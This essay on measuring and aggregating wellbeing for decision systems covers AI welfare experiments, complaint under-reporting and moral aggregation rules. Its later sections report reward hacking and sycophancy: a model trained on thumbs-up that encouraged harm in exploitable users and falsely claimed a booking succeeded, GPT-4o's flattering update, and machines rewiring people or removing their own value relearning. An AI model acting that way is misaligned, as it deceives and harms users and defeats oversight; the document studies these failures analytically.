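Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main reply to the objection that the agent felt nothing is that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness. They also think the agent might have felt something, since some theories of consciousness require only that a system represent its own states or share information widely among its parts. In support of their main reply, they point out that someone whose desires come true while she is asleep and unconscious may say on waking that her life has improved. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly as a human does but has no experiences, and then acquires a single,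 unchanging experience of a plain white field. It is hard to believe that things can go well for the being only once it has this experience. They conclude that if nothing could go well for it before, lack of consciousness wasn't the reason.

Neither example settles whether an unconscious agent can benefit. The sleeper wakes up and can be glad. The white field shows that an experience unconnected to anything the being wants adds nothing, but a being without any experience may still have nothing to gain. Parfit's case of the stranger who recovers already casts doubt on whether people benefit when a desire is fulfilled without their knowing. Anyone who shares that doubt has even less reason to think that an unconscious agent benefits. Someone who accepts the plain desire theory cannot avoid the conclusion that it does, and may see this as a reason to revise the theory.

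Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their argument would also attribute real desires to fictional characters and companies. A novelist might work out what each character would do from the character's beliefs and desires, and Microsoft acts as if it had goals. They reply that something has no real desires if each of its actions is explained by someone else's thoughts about that action, as a marionette's movements are. For example, when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because she thinks Microsoft is suing.

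Even if an AI system's moral standing is uncertain, researchers can test whether it gives consistent signs of wellbeing. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Each model then moved around a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, another coding problems, a third repetitive tasks, and the last criticism of the model. In some of the 90 sessions, the model paid or received coins in the rooms.

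When they could choose freely, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 read most letters in the room that matched their stated interests, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly. When that room cost ten times as much as the room of criticism, Opus 4 still read more there, an average of 6 letters compared with 4. When the room of criticism paid ten times as much instead, Opus 4 still slightly favoured its own topics, but both Sonnet models switched to the criticism.

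The price is a weaker test than it seems because the models could spend coins only on entering rooms, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. A second experiment gave models a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose and other parts of wellbeing. Their answers shifted after irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as a request to put a flower emoji after every word. Many other models mostly refused to answer because their developers had trained them not to describe themselves as having feelings. As Tagliabue and Dung note, such denials are not evidence that a model has no feelings, and a model's claim that it suffers would be no more reliable if it had been trained to make it. They remain unsure whether their experiments measured welfare at all.

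Those models are now old, and later tests look at internal states as well as choices. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and adds an experiment. It studies "functional welfare", meaning welfare-like behaviour that varies with how well a model represents itself as doing, whether or not the model has any moral status. When the researchers repeatedly rejected answers from the model Gemma 3, several indicators of frustration rose and the model broke rules more often. Different measures of functional welfare agree better in larger models, though capable models still show a good deal of incoherence.

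Sceptics can accept all of these results. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case Gemma's frustration affects what it does without being bad for it. Others doubt that anyone can yet measure AI welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend extreme caution in the meantime, and think it would be wrong to lower an AI system's wellbeing without a compensating benefit. That is reasonable advice for treating one agent, but counting every agent equally is riskier. Software is easy to copy, so anyone who could start a million agents with the same goal could outweigh the people of a city.

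### Who gets heard

Being in the count does little for people whose dissatisfaction never reaches the system. If a system relies on complaints, and each person in need complains at most once, the number it receives from an area is

complaints = people in need × share who complain.

Suppose that 100 people in the north of a city have damp homes and 60% of them complain, while 200 people in the south have damp homes and 20% complain. The housing office receives 60 complaints from the north and 40 from the south, so it sends its repair crews north. James's test of outcry would also wrongly favor the north, even though twice as many people in the south have damp homes.

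If the office knew what share of people with damp homes complain in each area, it could estimate that there are 100 damp homes in the north (60 / 0.6) and 200 in the south (40 / 0.2). It wouldn't need the exact southern share to know that the south has more damp homes, only that the share is below 40%. But the office can't work out the shares from complaints alone, because 40 complaints might come from 200 people in need or from only 40.

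Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, worked around this difficulty for problems in public places by using repeat reports. If a tree falls across a pavement, several people may report it. The first report shows that the problem exists, and later ones show how quickly people in that area report that kind of problem once it exists.

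The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, λ reports a day. On average the first report then arrives 1/λ days after the tree falls. To estimate λ, the researchers start a clock at the first report of each problem and stop it when an inspector or crew arrives, or after a fixed period. They then divide:

λ = (later reports about all the problems) / (total days on all the clocks).

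The reporting delay can be estimated without anyone observing when a branch fell. Suppose two districts each have 50 fallen branches, and the clock runs for four days on each, for a total of 200 days per district. If one district produces 40 further reports, λ is 40/200, or 0.2 per day, and a branch typically lies there for five days before anyone reports it. If the other produces 10, λ is 0.05 and the typical wait is 20 days.

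Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to over 100,000 reports about street trees in New York and over 900,000 reports about streets and water in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. The first report of a typical hazardous tree took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Areas with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents reported faster. In all areas, people reported serious problems faster than minor ones, so complaints do carry information about need.

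Slow reporting explained only part of the inequality. In Manhattan, the city typically dealt with the most dangerous trees within two days of the problem beginning, compared with 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, people reported such trees quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so a campaign to encourage complaints there would not have addressed the main cause of the delay.

The method can't easily handle private problems, such as damp, loneliness, a cruel employer or bedbugs in a flat, because several strangers rarely report them independently. People can also stop reporting for reasons other than reluctance. For instance, passers-by may see tape round a fallen tree and assume the city knows.

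Another approach is to look for need without waiting for complaints. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections, leaving out inspections that seemed to respond to a complaint. When conditions were equally bad, richer, whiter and better-educated neighbourhoods complained more. They also cite a study of rats in Washington, D.C., in which residents' reports did not accurately predict what inspectors found. The inspections covered only five of the 139 kinds of problem, so for the rest the model relied on patterns learned elsewhere. Those patterns may not carry over well, since areas with older residents reported more in this study but less in the research on trees.

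Attempts to make a system fair can reintroduce the same error. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on the automatic sorting of New York complaints, includes a fairness measure that compares the number of cases the city escalates with the number of complaints from each area. It warns that such a measure inherits unequal reporting unless someone corrects for that first. In the damp-homes example, equal treatment per complaint would give the north 60% of the repairs although it has only a third of the need.

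Liu and colleagues suggest that a city could rank problems by when they probably began instead of when someone first reported them. It could also send inspectors, without waiting for a request, to areas where people are slow to report problems. Both remedies help people who would never have complained, without requiring them to start complaining.

### Averages and totals

Once a system has decided whom to count and has found out how they are doing, it needs a rule for combining the results. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that efforts to give AI systems human values often leave this rule implicit. Conventional benefit–cost analysis is more explicit. It adds up what each affected person would be willing to pay, according to Beeson, Chilton and colleagues in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*. This gives rich people extra weight. A family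 that would pay £100 for a quieter street outweighs nine poorer families who would pay £10 each, even if the poorer families are losing more sleep.

Suppose instead that a system measures satisfaction directly, on a scale that everyone uses in the same way, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Five people score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. The table shows what happens if the last person dies, and how the result would differ if that person had scored −1.

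| Levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, −1 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 (the last person has died) | 32 | 8 |

The average rises from 6.6 to 8 when the last person dies, which is why Hibbard rejected the average. The figures would be the same if that person were alive but a survey had missed them, so the average doesn't show whether someone has died or is just missing from the records. Counting the dead person as 0 solves part of the problem, because the average then falls from 6.6 to 32 / 5 = 6.4.

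The total gives a better answer for the person at 1, because their death lowers it from 33 to 32. But the death of the person at −1 raises the total from 31 to 32, and counting that person as 0 after death doesn't help, since 0 is higher than −1. The result therefore depends heavily on which survey score is treated as zero. If a life is neither good nor bad at a score of 5, subtracting 5 from each of the original five scores gives 3, 3, 3, 3 and −4. The total is then 8 with the last person and 12 without them, so the death now looks like an improvement even though the survey answers are the same.

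Someone who counts desire fulfilment can reply that most unhappy people want to go on living, so killing them frustrates one of their strongest desires. That frustration will usually outweigh the dissatisfaction their deaths would remove, but people have a right not to be killed even when it doesn't. A ministry that uses totals should therefore apply them to choices about how to help people and forbid killing on separate grounds, which means accepting that satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters.

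Taken alone, James's phrase about the least sum of dissatisfactions would be worse than either rule, because a world with nobody in it contains no dissatisfaction. He can't have meant that, since he also wanted as many demands as possible to be satisfied.

A larger population can also have a higher total even when each person is much worse off. Five people at 8 total 40, while 401 people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, total 40.1. Parfit called the conclusion that the larger population is better "repugnant". Using the average avoids that conclusion, but it oddly implies that adding a happy child at 7 to a world of people at 8 makes that world worse. Neither problem arises for a nurse or a housing office whose choices don't affect who will exist.

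### Extra weight for the worst off

Suppose all five people will live, and the system can either add 2 to one of the people at 8 or add 1 to the person at 1. Helping the person at 8 would raise both the total and the average more, but many people would help the person at 1.

A rule can express that judgement by giving a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. One way is to add up the square roots of people's levels instead of the levels themselves:

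√10 − √8 ≈ 0.33, while √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41.

The smaller gain now counts for more. Parfit called views of this kind the priority view. They differ from a concern for equality. Someone who values equality would see some good in lowering the people at 8 to 1, but the square-root rule counts that only as a loss.

The number of people helped still matters under this rule. Raising someone from 8 to 9 adds about 0.17, so raising two such people by a point each (0.34) counts for less than raising the person at 1 by a point, but raising three (0.51) counts for more. A steeper rule would favour the worst off more strongly. The most extreme rule counts only the lowest level, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed for the basic goods that a society distributes. It would use all available resources for a tiny improvement for the person at 1 before doing anything for the others.

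Hibbard's loving mother behaves roughly as the priority view recommends, but he didn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get. There is no special reason to use the square root, so someone has to choose a function, and reasonable people will choose differently.

There is also an argument against giving the worse-off any extra weight. Suppose a woman has an even chance of waking up tomorrow with a satisfaction level of 8 or of 1. Today she can arrange to gain 2 in the first case or 1 in the second. If she cares only about her expected satisfaction, she should choose the 2. Under the square-root rule, others should choose the 1 on her behalf, which seems to mean giving her less of what is good for her. Defenders of the rule can answer that she gets whatever her choice brings, whereas with two people, one person's extra satisfaction doesn't make up for the other's misery. That is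 a good reason to favour the worse-off of two people, but it doesn't explain why the rule should apply to her.

A moral weighting is also easy to confuse with a correction for how people use survey scales. If people report the square root of what they feel, a ministry that adds up their raw answers already applies the square-root rule without knowing it. Taking square roots of those answers would apply the extra weight twice.

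### The lost soul

James posed a severe test for all these rules. He imagined a world in which millions are permanently happy on the one condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" leads a life of lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept happiness on those terms, even if part of us were tempted.

James used the case to show that some moral feelings don't come from associating things with pleasure and pain. He didn't apply it to his own principle, but the principle seems to fail it. If a million people each gain one point and the lost soul loses 10,000, the total rises by 990,000. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't rule out the bargain either. If each point the lost soul loses counted fifty times, the loss would come to 500,000, which is still less than the million points gained. Whatever fixed weight is used, the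 gains will exceed the weighted loss if enough people benefit.

James could reply that our horror is itself a dissatisfaction and belongs in the sum. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), which she based on this passage, describes a city that depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens leave after seeing the child, and others stay. But if nobody knew about the child, there would be no horror to count, and it would be strange if keeping the secret made the arrangement better.

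William James has a more promising answer when he says that the winning side should do some justice to the interests of the side that lost. The bargain fails that test because the lost soul gets nothing from it. Read this way, though, the principle limits what may be done to a person, however large the total satisfaction.

Another reply is to compare people one at a time. None of the millions would lose anything close to what the lost soul suffers, so none of them has as serious a complaint. But numbers sometimes matter. If ending the lost soul's torture meant leaving a thousand others in torture almost as bad, most people would think the thousand should come first. On a moderate version of this view, numbers count when the harms are similarly serious, but small pleasures cannot add up to outweigh torture.

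That version seems closest to what people believe, but it is hard to state exactly. A year of torture for one person may be less bad than a year of slightly milder torture for a thousand people, which may be less bad than something milder still for a million. After enough steps, one person's torture comes out less bad than a vast number of headaches. Anyone who rejects that result has to reject one of the steps, and none looks obviously wrong.

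A system that counts only its users, or only complaints, would miss the lost soul long before any of this arithmetic began.

### The utility monster

Nozick also tested these rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by imagining a utility monster, a creature that gets far more satisfaction from anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. A rule that maximises total satisfaction would require giving the monster everything, and even sacrificing everyone else to it.

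James had accepted something similar. He wrote that if a divine consciousness exists, its demands carry the most obligation "simply because they are the greatest in amount". Believers may accept this because they think God is good, but James's reason depends only on the size of the demands, so it would apply equally to a greedy monster.

Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a creature. Its life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know, and when we try to picture it we probably picture a glutton with ordinary feelings, so our reaction may be unreliable. This is a fair warning about the most extreme version, but a milder one is easy to imagine. If one child in a family enjoyed every treat twice as much as the other children did, few parents would give that child all the treats.

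Giving extra weight to the worse-off explains the parents' reluctance, since the favoured child soon has more than the rest. Whether it stops the monster depends on how much extra weight they get. Suppose the monster's satisfaction is 10,000 and it would gain 1,000 by taking one point from a person at 8. If we add up the square roots of everyone's satisfaction, the monster's gain adds 4.9 and the person's loss subtracts 0.2, so the monster gets the point. If we use logarithms, which favour the worse-off more strongly, the gain adds 0.095 and the loss subtracts 0.134, so the person keeps it. But even with logarithms, the monster would get the point if taking it doubled the monster's satisfaction, since that would add 0.69.

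A satisfaction scale that stops at 10 would keep the utility monster from dominating the total, because it could answer only 10, the same as a person who has had a very good year. The limit protects everyone else by accident. It would also hide the severity of a patient's pain if that pain were a hundred times worse than anything the scale's designers had in mind.

That patient's needs might be as expensive as the monster's, and each hour of relief might do more good than anything else a hospital could buy. Yet most people would feel very differently about spending the money on the patient, who is worse off than anyone else, than on the monster, who is already better off than everyone else. This suggests that they object less to one individual's needs outweighing everyone else's than to sacrificing people for someone who already has more.

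## What happens when a system acts to improve the signs

A decision system that counts everyone and adds up their satisfaction fairly still has to act on signs. Acting to improve a sign can break the link with wellbeing that made the sign useful.

Suppose a company that runs care homes scores each home by how cheerful its residents look, and

score = wellbeing + display.

Display is whatever makes residents look cheerful without improving their lives, such as coaching them to smile for visitors. As long as nobody tries to raise the score, display is about the same in every home, and the homes with higher scores are better to live in. Then the company gives a manager a budget of 10 and tells her to raise the score. A unit of wellbeing, through better food or more night staff, costs 2, and a unit of display costs 1. If she cares only about the score, she buys ten units of display instead of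 five units of wellbeing.

The score stopped being good evidence once it became her target, but this failure depends on the prices. If display cost 3, she would spend the whole budget on wellbeing. A system can therefore behave for years as its designers hoped, then change abruptly when it finds a way to produce display for less than 2.

Training a system on people's smiles can work when the system has few ways to make them smile. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) showed 334 computer-generated sketches to 28 people while webcams recorded their faces. A model then learned to produce sketches predicted to bring more smiles and fewer frowns. In a later test, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the original model's sketches 1,770 times. Some of the recorded smiles were misleading, since people also smiled at scribbles and at their own faces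 on the screen. But the model could change only the sketches, so it could affect smiles only through what it drew. It seems to have learned, for example, that people like cats with large, smiling faces.

The software also has to read faces fairly well. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program learned from feedback predicted from trainers' faces. When fewer than 79% of the predictions were right, it did only a little better than a program that learned from random feedback.

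### The dispute over tiny smiling faces

Hibbard's 2001 proposal gave the same kind of target to a far more powerful machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that the machine could get its reward by giving people a drug that made them euphoric, or by building vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long term, such as family, freedom and worthwhile work.

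In 2004 Hibbard changed the proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, rather than having a fixed ability to recognise it. People's agreement would reward the machine for recognising happiness correctly, and happiness, as the machine had learned to recognise it, would reward everything else it did. Hibbard thought this safer because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

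The best-known exchange began when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted the 2001 version and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in a June 2006 message that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than any person and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 version instead. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

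Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that the machine could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but argued that noticing the difference doesn't settle whether both belong in the category that earns the reward. He developed this argument in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. Someone sorting paintings, for example, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile because he knew what he wanted the machine to do, but a set of labelled photographs doesn't include that purpose.

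Labelled examples can fit many different rules for what counts as a smile. There are 2³ = 8 possible images made of three black or white pixels, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels five of the images, there are still 2³ = 8 ways to sort the other three, all consistent with the labels. With real photographs, the number of possible sortings is vastly larger. The learning method has to select one, and it may not be the one the trainer had in mind.

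Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army, though he had never found its source and said it might not be true. Researchers trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on photographs they had held back. It failed when the Army tested it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

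He thought the 2004 version had the same fault, because a machine rewarded by human agreement could manufacture whatever it classified as agreement. It might fill space with crude imitations of programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

### The wrong category and the forced smile

*Magical Categories* contains two objections that people often confuse. The machine may learn the wrong category and count a molecular smiley as a smile, or it may learn the right category and then produce smiles by force. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that recognises every human smile just as Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it wires their faces into permanent smiles, which makes what the care-home example calls display easy to produce.

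The objection about categories is weaker now than it was in 2008. Programs trained on enough examples can sort unfamiliar cases much as people do, and current language models can explain why a smiley is not a happy person. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea that a neural network could learn to choose good chess moves from won and lost games. In 2017 the program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by learning from games against itself, although it also searched ahead through possible moves. Hibbard's later defenders add that he never proposed a detector of smile shapes, since faces were only one of the signs his machines would read.

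But a recogniser that handles ordinary cases well can still fail on the unusual cases that a system finds when it searches for high scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an example from the development of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then trained the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model had been a reasonable guide, but the developers took this training too far with the chatbot's twelfth version, which learned to write replies that the reward model overrated. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, measured engagement fell by 2.9%.

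Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails for a different reason. A machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they had rewarded, just as the care-home manager knows that coached smiles aren't happiness but seeks them because the company rewards her for smiles. Defenders can answer that the recogniser sets the reward, so a better recogniser would also give the machine a better target. That is a fair reply, provided that good recognition arrives while people can still correct the machine. So far the timing has favoured Hibbard, because today's models already have a good grasp of what people mean by happiness and developers can still retrain them.

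Recognizing smiles more accurately doesn't answer the objection that a system could force people to smile, because a smile surgically wired in place is still a human smile. Rewarding happiness instead of smiles would rule out the surgery but not the drug, which may produce real pleasure. A hedonist might accept that result, but most people who reject Nozick's experience machine would not. Hibbard's 2003 answer doesn't help much either, because a good model of what makes people happy would include family and freedom but would also predict that a drug works faster and more reliably.

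The 2004 change therefore helps with cases that nobody thought of at the start. If people can go on correcting the machine, they can rule on those cases as they arise. The change doesn't help with forced signs of wellbeing, because a machine that can force people to smile can probably also force them to agree.

### Hibbard's later view

Hibbard came to accept the objection about force. He took a step towards this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), which deals with machines that deceive themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets a machine alter what its own sensors report. They argued that a machine rewarded through its observations would use the box to give itself perfect observations. Hibbard proposed that the machine should instead build a model of the world from its observations and value the states of that world. He gave the example of his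 dogs, which he believed were resting happily in the kitchen though he could neither see nor hear them. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he did not want a device that would show him happy dogs.

This protects the machine's view of people but doesn't stop the machine from changing the people themselves. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015), Hibbard wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness. An illustration in the book shows a machine performing brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him.

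Hibbard's solution was to let people as they are now judge the future. Let *V*ₙₒᵥ(*w*) be the rating from 0 to 1 that a woman would give today to a future *w*, and let *V*ₗₐₜₑᵣ(*w*) be the rating she would give once she was living in it. Suppose that today she would give 0.8 to a future with her family and 0.1 to one in which a machine keeps her drugged. Once living in them, she would still rate the first 0.8 but would rate the second 1. A machine that maximises *V*ₗₐₜₑᵣ would therefore drug her, while one that maximises *V*ₙₒᵥ would leave her with her family, because changing her tastes would not raise its score. Hibbard also counted only people who already exist, so that the machine could not raise its score by creating new people who are easier to please.

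To get these ratings, the machine would watch people for a long time and build a detailed model of each one. It would then have each simulated person explore a simulated future and rate it. Hibbard admitted that this would be very intrusive.

The ratings are still only signs of wellbeing, and the machine would search an enormous number of futures for the ones that score highest. Some of these might look wonderful on a short visit but be miserable to live in. Hibbard conceded that exploring a simulated future is less accurate than living through it, but he expected people generally to give catastrophes low ratings. That seems right for obvious catastrophes, but less so for a slow loss of friendship or freedom that a visitor wouldn't notice.

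Present values also go out of date. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe to have machines run the world by our old values for ever, just as we wouldn't want to live by the prejudices of past centuries, so he wanted the machine to relearn people's values regularly. But stopping the relearning would help a machine maximise today's values, because after relearning it would pursue different ones. Hibbard recognised this conflict. He made relearning a fixed part of the machine's design, and developed a more complicated design to keep the machine from removing it.

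### Language models trained on users' approval

Developers have trained language models on a sign much like the ones Hibbard proposed for his machine, which nobody has built. The sign is the thumbs-up that users give to replies they like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using other language models to simulate the users and rate its replies.

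At first, almost all of the model's replies were acceptable. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, because those users gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. In another test, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to say that it had booked the ticket, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

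The researchers then made the simulated users more realistic, so that only 2% of those talking to a chatbot therapist approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to sound advice and the other two give one only to harmful encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, but one that gives those two harmful encouragement instead gets 100. Average approval is therefore highest when the chatbot harms the people who are easiest to exploit, and someone who checks a few typical conversations will probably see nothing wrong.

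The model still gave sound advice to everyone else, so it hadn't lost the ability. This looks much more like the care-home manager's failure than a mistake about categories. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. The researchers added examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, but the harmful advice hardly decreased. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking test the trained model no longer lied but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. The experiment had no real users, and the descriptions of the exploitable users hinted that they were gullible, though the results held without those hints. Larger models from another family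 also became more harmful after the same training.

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up reward was therefore probably one cause, but nobody has shown that it was the only one.

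Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who liked it. Their approval was poor evidence that the update was good, because a flattering model tends to win users' approval whether that approval is used to train the model or to test it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

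Research suggests that people often approve of things that do not benefit them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the study (2025) reports that participants still rated the flattering model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

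In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before. The flattering chatbot seems to have raised the standard by which they judged their friends, since it made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

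The difference is small, and the study tested exposure to flattery, not training on approval. But it shows how such training could go wrong even if every rating is sincere. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one. A developer who chose a chatbot by that preference, or by how people felt after each conversation, would pick the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

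Conversations outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users who had sent messages written by the model later regretted it and said the words weren't theirs. The researchers accept that the high ratings may instead reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

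Thumbs-up ratings also depend on when in a conversation users choose to give them. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often skip the rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and reward the final answer instead. A model trained to predict ratings therefore favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the model favours flattery too.

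Rewarding a system for other measures of a person's reaction can have similar effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes two models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. After this training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made up facts more than four times as often.

Affirmation isn't always harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued it as a kind of therapy, and one thought it had improved another user's mental health and life. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who see a reply as flattering also tend to see it as empathetic. A developer who penalises everything that looks like flattery may therefore remove some comfort that people need.

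### Keeping some signs out of training

A sign that a system never trains on can show whether the system is improving people's wellbeing or only the appearance of it. The care-home company might reward managers for residents' cheerful faces but also ask relatives, without telling the managers, how well the residents have been sleeping. If cheerfulness rises and sleep doesn't change, someone should visit the home to check whether the residents are better off.

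Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Leaving out such ratings would lose some useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But as the booking test showed, a chatbot can also avoid a thumbs-down by hiding its failure. As a compromise, *CharacterFlywheel* used predicted ratings to help rank possible replies when selecting training examples, but not as a direct reward.

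A sign that stays out of training can still become a target if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes. If a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a hidden test by luck and developers try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The test also has to measure the right harm. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on their manipulative models, and the scores often hardly changed. OpenAI's testers were uneasy, which was a warning from outside the company's measures, but OpenAI gave it too little weight.

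### Asking people later

People can often judge a system's help better after seeing the results. Someone whose chatbot has lied about booking a flight may give it a thumbs-up that evening, but not after finding out at the airport that they have no booking. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for designing language models around users' wellbeing, says immediate satisfaction is sometimes a misleading proxy for what is valuable. It recommends looking at effects over days, weeks or longer, including whether people regret less and make progress towards their goals. This would also be a fairer way to judge help that is unpleasant at first, such as hard exercise or honest criticism.

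Later answers cost more to collect and arrive too slowly to correct a system that changes every few weeks. They also leave out people who have stopped answering, who may include those the system harmed most. A person a chatbot has misled for a month may be just as misled when the survey arrives. The person should therefore learn what the system did before answering, as Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed suggests.

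Measuring how people feel after a delay is safer as a check on a system than as its new training target. Training a system on how people feel after three months gives it an incentive to influence them for all three months. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training for distant rewards.

### Staying uncertain about what a sign means

A system that treats a sign as evidence has a reason to find out whether the sign is still accurate. Suppose that the care-home manager now cares about wellbeing itself. She hears of a new activity programme that makes residents look more cheerful for 1 a unit, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that they really are happier. Spending the whole budget of 10 on it gives an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of wellbeing, compared with 5 from better food and staffing. But if she first spends 1 on finding out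 whether the programme works, she can put the remaining 9 into whichever option is better, and expects

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 7.2.

A manager who cared only about the score would spend nothing on finding out, because the programme raises the score by 10 either way.

The calculation holds only if the manager can get an honest answer. If she can coach residents' answers as easily as their smiles, asking them won't keep her from being misled by her own methods. She must also take seriously the risk that she is wrong, because a system that had become certain that molecular smileys are happy would have no reason to ask.

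Developers can apply a cruder form of this caution by limiting how hard a system pursues a sign. After the twelfth version failed, the developers in *CharacterFlywheel* decided that their reward model should rate a new version above the old one no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. Higher figures suggested that the chatbot was writing replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The next versions increased engagement among real users, but engagement is also only a sign, so a limit of this kind can keep a chatbot engaging without making it good for anyone.

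### Limiting what a system may change in people

The surest protection against forced smiles is to forbid a system from improving signs of wellbeing by altering the people who show them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns what each user wants could gradually shift those wants to suit its own ends, while appearing only to serve the user. Hibbard's rule of judging the future by people's present values removes the reward for changing what they want.

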